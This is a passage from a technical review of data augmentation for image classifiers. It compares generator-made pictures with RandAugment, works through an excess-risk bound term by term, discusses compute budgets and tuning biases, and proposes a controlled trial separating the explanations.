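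| Diff-Mix | 49.7% | 31.6% | 11.0% | 24.7% | 5.0% | 24.9% |

The result on sketches rose sharply, from 2.3% to 24.9%, in an experiment where Li and colleagues changed the prompts to "a [domain name] image of a [class name]". The prompts therefore named the styles in the test, and the generator had already learned to draw most of them. Li and colleagues describe the target data as completely unseen, which is true of the classifier but not of the whole system. They also suggest that clip art, paintings and sketches improved most because the generator had learned those styles best, which supports the outside-data explanation.

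Accuracy on the source domain also doubled, so part of the gain on sketches probably comes from recognising the objects better in general. The table has no group with random augmentation and none with prompts that leave out the style. The method is sensible for someone who knows that sketches are coming and has a generator that can draw them, but it isn't a test of single-domain generalisation.

### Generators that see only the classifier's own data

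Kua and Song removed outside data by training every generator from scratch on the classifier's own training set, and every classifier from random weights. Their experiments cover four kinds of generator, four classifiers and six datasets. The generators were a variational autoencoder (VAE), which makes rather blurry pictures, and three diffusion-related models, which make sharper ones.

They also included the control missing from UniDiffDA. On the four colour datasets, a comparison group received the same number of added pictures, but made by RandAugment with N = 2 and M = 9. On the two greyscale datasets, it received slightly rotated and shifted pictures. The classifier took the same number of optimiser steps in both groups. The table shows averages over three runs with one added picture per real one, and gives the best of the four generators in each case:

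| Classifier | Dataset | Real only | RandAugment added | Best generator added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.85% | 95.11% | 94.51% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 85.44% | 87.60% | 89.09% |
| Swin-T | CIFAR-10 | 87.67% | 89.73% | 90.56% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 82.52% | 85.77% | 86.90% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 76.66% | 76.85% | 75.93% |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 58.69% | 61.29% | 63.07% |
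| Swin-T | CIFAR-100 | 58.66% | 61.41% | 64.47% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | CIFAR-100 | 41.92% | 46.55% | 51.43% |

For ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier, RandAugment beat all four generators on both datasets. It also did so when Kua and Song kept only 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the real pictures. For the other three classifiers, the best generator beat RandAugment, which achieved between 47% and 74% of the generator's gain.

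The largest gains came when eight generated pictures were added for each real one, which meant nine times as many optimiser steps. In that setting, ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.92% to 66.41%. Kua and Song report that conventional augmentation achieves most of these gains with the same number of steps. Without that comparison, the whole rise would have seemed to come from the generator.

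Generated pictures were riskier on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. With eight added pictures per real one, RandAugment raised accuracy for all four classifiers by 0.8 to 2.4 points, while pictures from DDPM, a standard diffusion model, lowered it for all four by 1.1 to 5.0 points. The best single result still came from a generator, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.5 points.

If anything, this version of RandAugment is weak. Kua and Song generated the augmented images once, before training, instead of sampling new transformations on every pass through the data. They also used the settings that Cubuk and colleagues found best for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, without tuning them for tiny images or other networks.

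The two benchmarks overlap enough for a rough estimate of how much outside data helps. With 90 real CIFAR-100 pictures per class, Kua and Song's best generator raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%, and RandAugment raised it to 55.6%. With 100 per class, Stable Diffusion raised the accuracy of Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 55.2% to as much as 71.4%. The larger gain suggests that Stable Diffusion's outside training data adds several percentage points. But Li and colleagues also used a larger network and added five times as many generated pictures per real one, so outside data can't explain the whole difference.

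### The excess-risk bound term by term

A generator trained only on the classifier's data can't add facts about the world, so it isn't obvious why its pictures should help. Kua and Song approach this through the excess risk, which is how far a classifier's expected loss lies above the lowest that its type of network could achieve. Let n be the number of real pictures, α the number of generated pictures per real one, P the real distribution and G the generator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors,

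$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;\text{discrepancy}+\text{sample size}+S+\text{dependence}+\hat R$$

In the terms below, M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss counts errors.

- The first term, $M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)\cdot\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}$, is the cost of training on imperfect pictures. $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to any event. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The fraction grows from 0 towards 2 as α rises.
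- The second term, $M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}}$, reflects the benefit of a larger training set. It shrinks as α rises, and shrinks most when n is small.
- S measures how sensitive the classifier is to its training data. If changing one training picture can change the loss on any picture by at most β, then

$$S=\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\alpha n\log\tfrac1\delta}+\big(\log n+\alpha\log(\alpha n)\big)\log\tfrac1\delta\right)$$

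- The fourth term, $M\mathcal{T}\cdot\frac{\log n\,\log(1/\delta)}{1+\alpha}$, covers the generator's dependence on the same data. $\mathcal{T}$ is the most that the distribution of the generated set can change when one real picture changes. It is zero for a generator that never saw the classifier's data.
- $\hat R$ is the classifier's average loss on its own training mixture.

The proof splits the excess risk into three parts. The first is the gap between the classifier's true loss and its training loss, the second is the gap between its training loss and the best classifier's, and the third is the gap between the best classifier's training loss and its true loss. An earlier theorem by Zheng, Wu and Li bounds the first part. Kua and Song also use it to bound the third, by applying it to an imaginary algorithm that returns the best classifier whatever data it receives. The discrepancy term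 appears once in each of these two bounds, so its factor includes a 2.

The bound is loose for CIFAR-10, which leaves 45,000 real pictures for training. With α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term falls by about 0.002, from 0.0082 to 0.0058. The first term equals the total variation distance, which is at least about 0.03 even for the best-matching generator. If the omitted constants are all 1, the sum of these two terms increases, yet that generator raised ViT's accuracy by 3.65 points. If β is 1, the only value guaranteed for counting errors, S is above 100, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

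Kua and Song therefore use the bound only to interpret trends. They estimate a minimum for the total variation distance from the largest gap between any classifier's error on real test pictures and its error on generated ones. On CIFAR-100, the estimate was 0.70 for the VAE and between 0.08 and 0.17 for the other three generators, and the VAE helped least. The same pattern appeared on five of the six datasets. Part of this could be an artefact, because the estimated distance and the accuracy gains are calculated from some of the same test errors.

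Classifiers gain different amounts from added data because they start with different amounts of excess risk. Added data can't reduce a classifier's loss by more than this excess, which is the gap between its starting loss and the lowest loss its type of network can reach. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 starts with an error of 23% and ConvNeXt-V2 with 58%, so ConvNeXt-V2 has much more room to improve.

### What these tests imply for domain shift

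Kua and Song test only on new images from the same source as the training data. Their main lesson for domain shift is that any experiment that enlarges a training set needs a comparison group with the same number of conventionally augmented images, whatever the test set is.

The ranking of the methods in these experiments may not carry over to domain shift. A classifier that is close to its limit on photographs can still be very bad at sketches, so even ResNet-18 may have plenty of room to improve. The discrepancy term can also penalize a useful generator. A generator that makes sketches from photographs has a total variation distance from its source close to 1, the worst possible value in the bound, but its pictures could be the most useful ones for a sketch test. A generator trained only on photographs is unlikely to produce such pictures, so these experiments can't show how much they would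 help.

### Three kinds of budget

Methods trained for equal optimiser steps can still use different amounts of compute. Kua and Song trained most of their generators for 9 million image updates. Making eight pictures with DDPM for each of CIFAR-10's 45,000 training pictures takes another 90 million passes through the generator, at 250 per picture. RandAugment needs no generator. In UniDiffDA, the whole procedure on 100 ImageNet classes took 25 to 31 GPU hours with generated pictures and 1 hour without. That gap is closing, though. A faster sampler cut generation for Diff-Mix from about 20 hours to 4, and with better prompts Diff-Mix's accuracy still rose from 78.29% to 79.87%.

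Worst-case methods use their extra computation for passes through the classifier. Cho and Chunara point out that many of them also need an auxiliary network to choose the changes. AdvST doesn't, but because of its search, an epoch on PACS can still take up to 51 times as much computation as ordinary training.

A third budget is the number of settings that researchers try. For ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues searched a grid of 18 combinations of N and M. If an AdvST run took the full 51 times as much compute as a RandAugment run, the same compute would cover that whole grid twice. Comparing AdvST with a single RandAugment run at default settings is therefore weak evidence about which method makes better use of a fixed amount of compute.

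### Tuning, seeds and pretraining

Published RandAugment baselines differ by several points, and authors often copy baseline scores from earlier tables while giving their own methods more attention. Zheng and colleagues report the variation over five runs for AdvST but not for its competitors. They also say that they didn't specifically tune AdvST's settings. Yet the step size of the search was 0.2 on Digits, 5.0 on PACS and 1.0 on DomainNet, and the weight on the term that discourages overconfidence ranged from 0.01 on OfficeHome to 10 on Digits. They don't explain how they chose these values.

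Researchers sometimes choose settings directly from target-domain scores. Cho and Chunara chose to average 80% of the parameters after a grid search, and the table they cite for this choice lists accuracy on the target domains. This probably inflated their result only slightly, because averaging 60% did about as well. Comparing many settings can inflate a result more. If 18 settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring one will look about 1.8 points better than it is.

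In UniDiffDA, Li and colleagues tuned the classifier's learning rate and batch size using only real images, which if anything favours ordinary training. They also searched for the best editing strength and way to combine real and generated images, but they describe no similar search for Mixup or CutMix.

Three runs per method are too few to detect small differences. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two three-run averages is about 2.3 points. That is more than twice the one-point advantage that Xiao and colleagues found for worst-case geometry, also with three runs. Repeated runs may also miss some sources of variation. Kua and Song varied the classifier's seed but trained each generator only once per training set, so a generator that happened to train well would raise the scores in all three runs.

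Pretraining can favour one method even when every method starts from the same network. AdvST's networks for PACS and DomainNet were pretrained on ImageNet. About 5,000 of ImageNet's pictures (0.4%) are clearly renditions, which is half as many pictures as PACS contains. A method that preserves more of what the network learned from them could do better on sketches for that reason rather than because of its augmentation. On PACS, Zheng and colleagues also kept the normalisation statistics from ImageNet fixed while training AdvST, to help transfer knowledge, and they don't say whether they did the same for the RandAugment network. The Digits trial avoids this problem because its small network was trained from scratch, and AdvST was well ahead there too.

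### A trial that could separate the explanations

A decisive trial would change the selection rule and nothing else. Cho and Chunara write random and loss-guided selection as a single formula over a shared list of transformations. Their version gives preference to low values of an objective, so choosing difficult pictures requires the opposite sign:

$$P(\tau_i)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,\ell(f_\theta(\tau_i(x)),\,y)}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\,\ell(f_\theta(\tau_j(x)),\,y)}}$$

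At κ = 0, every transformation is equally likely, which is random augmentation. As κ grows, the transformation with the highest loss becomes more likely to be chosen. For three versions of a picture with losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.1, κ = 1 gives probabilities of 10%, 18% and 72%. At κ = 3, the probability of choosing the hardest version rises to 98%. Testing several values of κ would show whether moderate selection helps and strong selection hurts, as happened with AugMax and Deliberate Practice.

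For each training picture, the program would draw the same number of candidates from the same operations and strength ranges, whatever the value of κ. The loss terms, stored pictures, normalisation and number of optimiser steps would also stay the same. Eight groups would cover the main explanations:

| Group | Added pictures | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, with the same number of steps | – |
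| B | Hand-written transformations | Random |
| C | Hand-written transformations | Hard |
| D | Hand-written transformations, with C's total computation | Random |
| E | Generated | Random |
| F | Generated | Hard |
| G | Retrieved from the generator's training data | Random |
| H | Retrieved from the generator's training data | Hard |

C minus B is the effect of selecting for difficulty. In D, the computation used for C's search would go to longer training and more tuning instead, so C minus D shows whether the search is a better use of that computation. E minus G compares generation with direct access to the same outside data. If F minus E is larger than C minus B, selection is more useful with generated pictures than with hand-written transformations.

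People would need to check a random sample of pictures from every group for wrong labels, without knowing each picture's group. Without this check, a poor result for F could mean either that hard pictures don't help or that many of them no longer show their class. Prompts and retrieval queries could name the class but not the target style. Researchers would choose all settings on separate benchmarks, such as DomainNet, and then test once on PACS, on another hospital's slides and on unfamiliar corruptions. Half the runs could start from random weights and half from a network trained on a set of photographs with the renditions removed.

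The number of runs depends on how much scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. Over five runs, AdvST's accuracy on PACS sketches had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a one-point difference on sketches would therefore take about 36 runs per group. At the 1.9 hours per run that Zhang and colleagues report for AdvST on PACS, groups A to D would take at most about 270 hours for one source domain and one kind of starting network.
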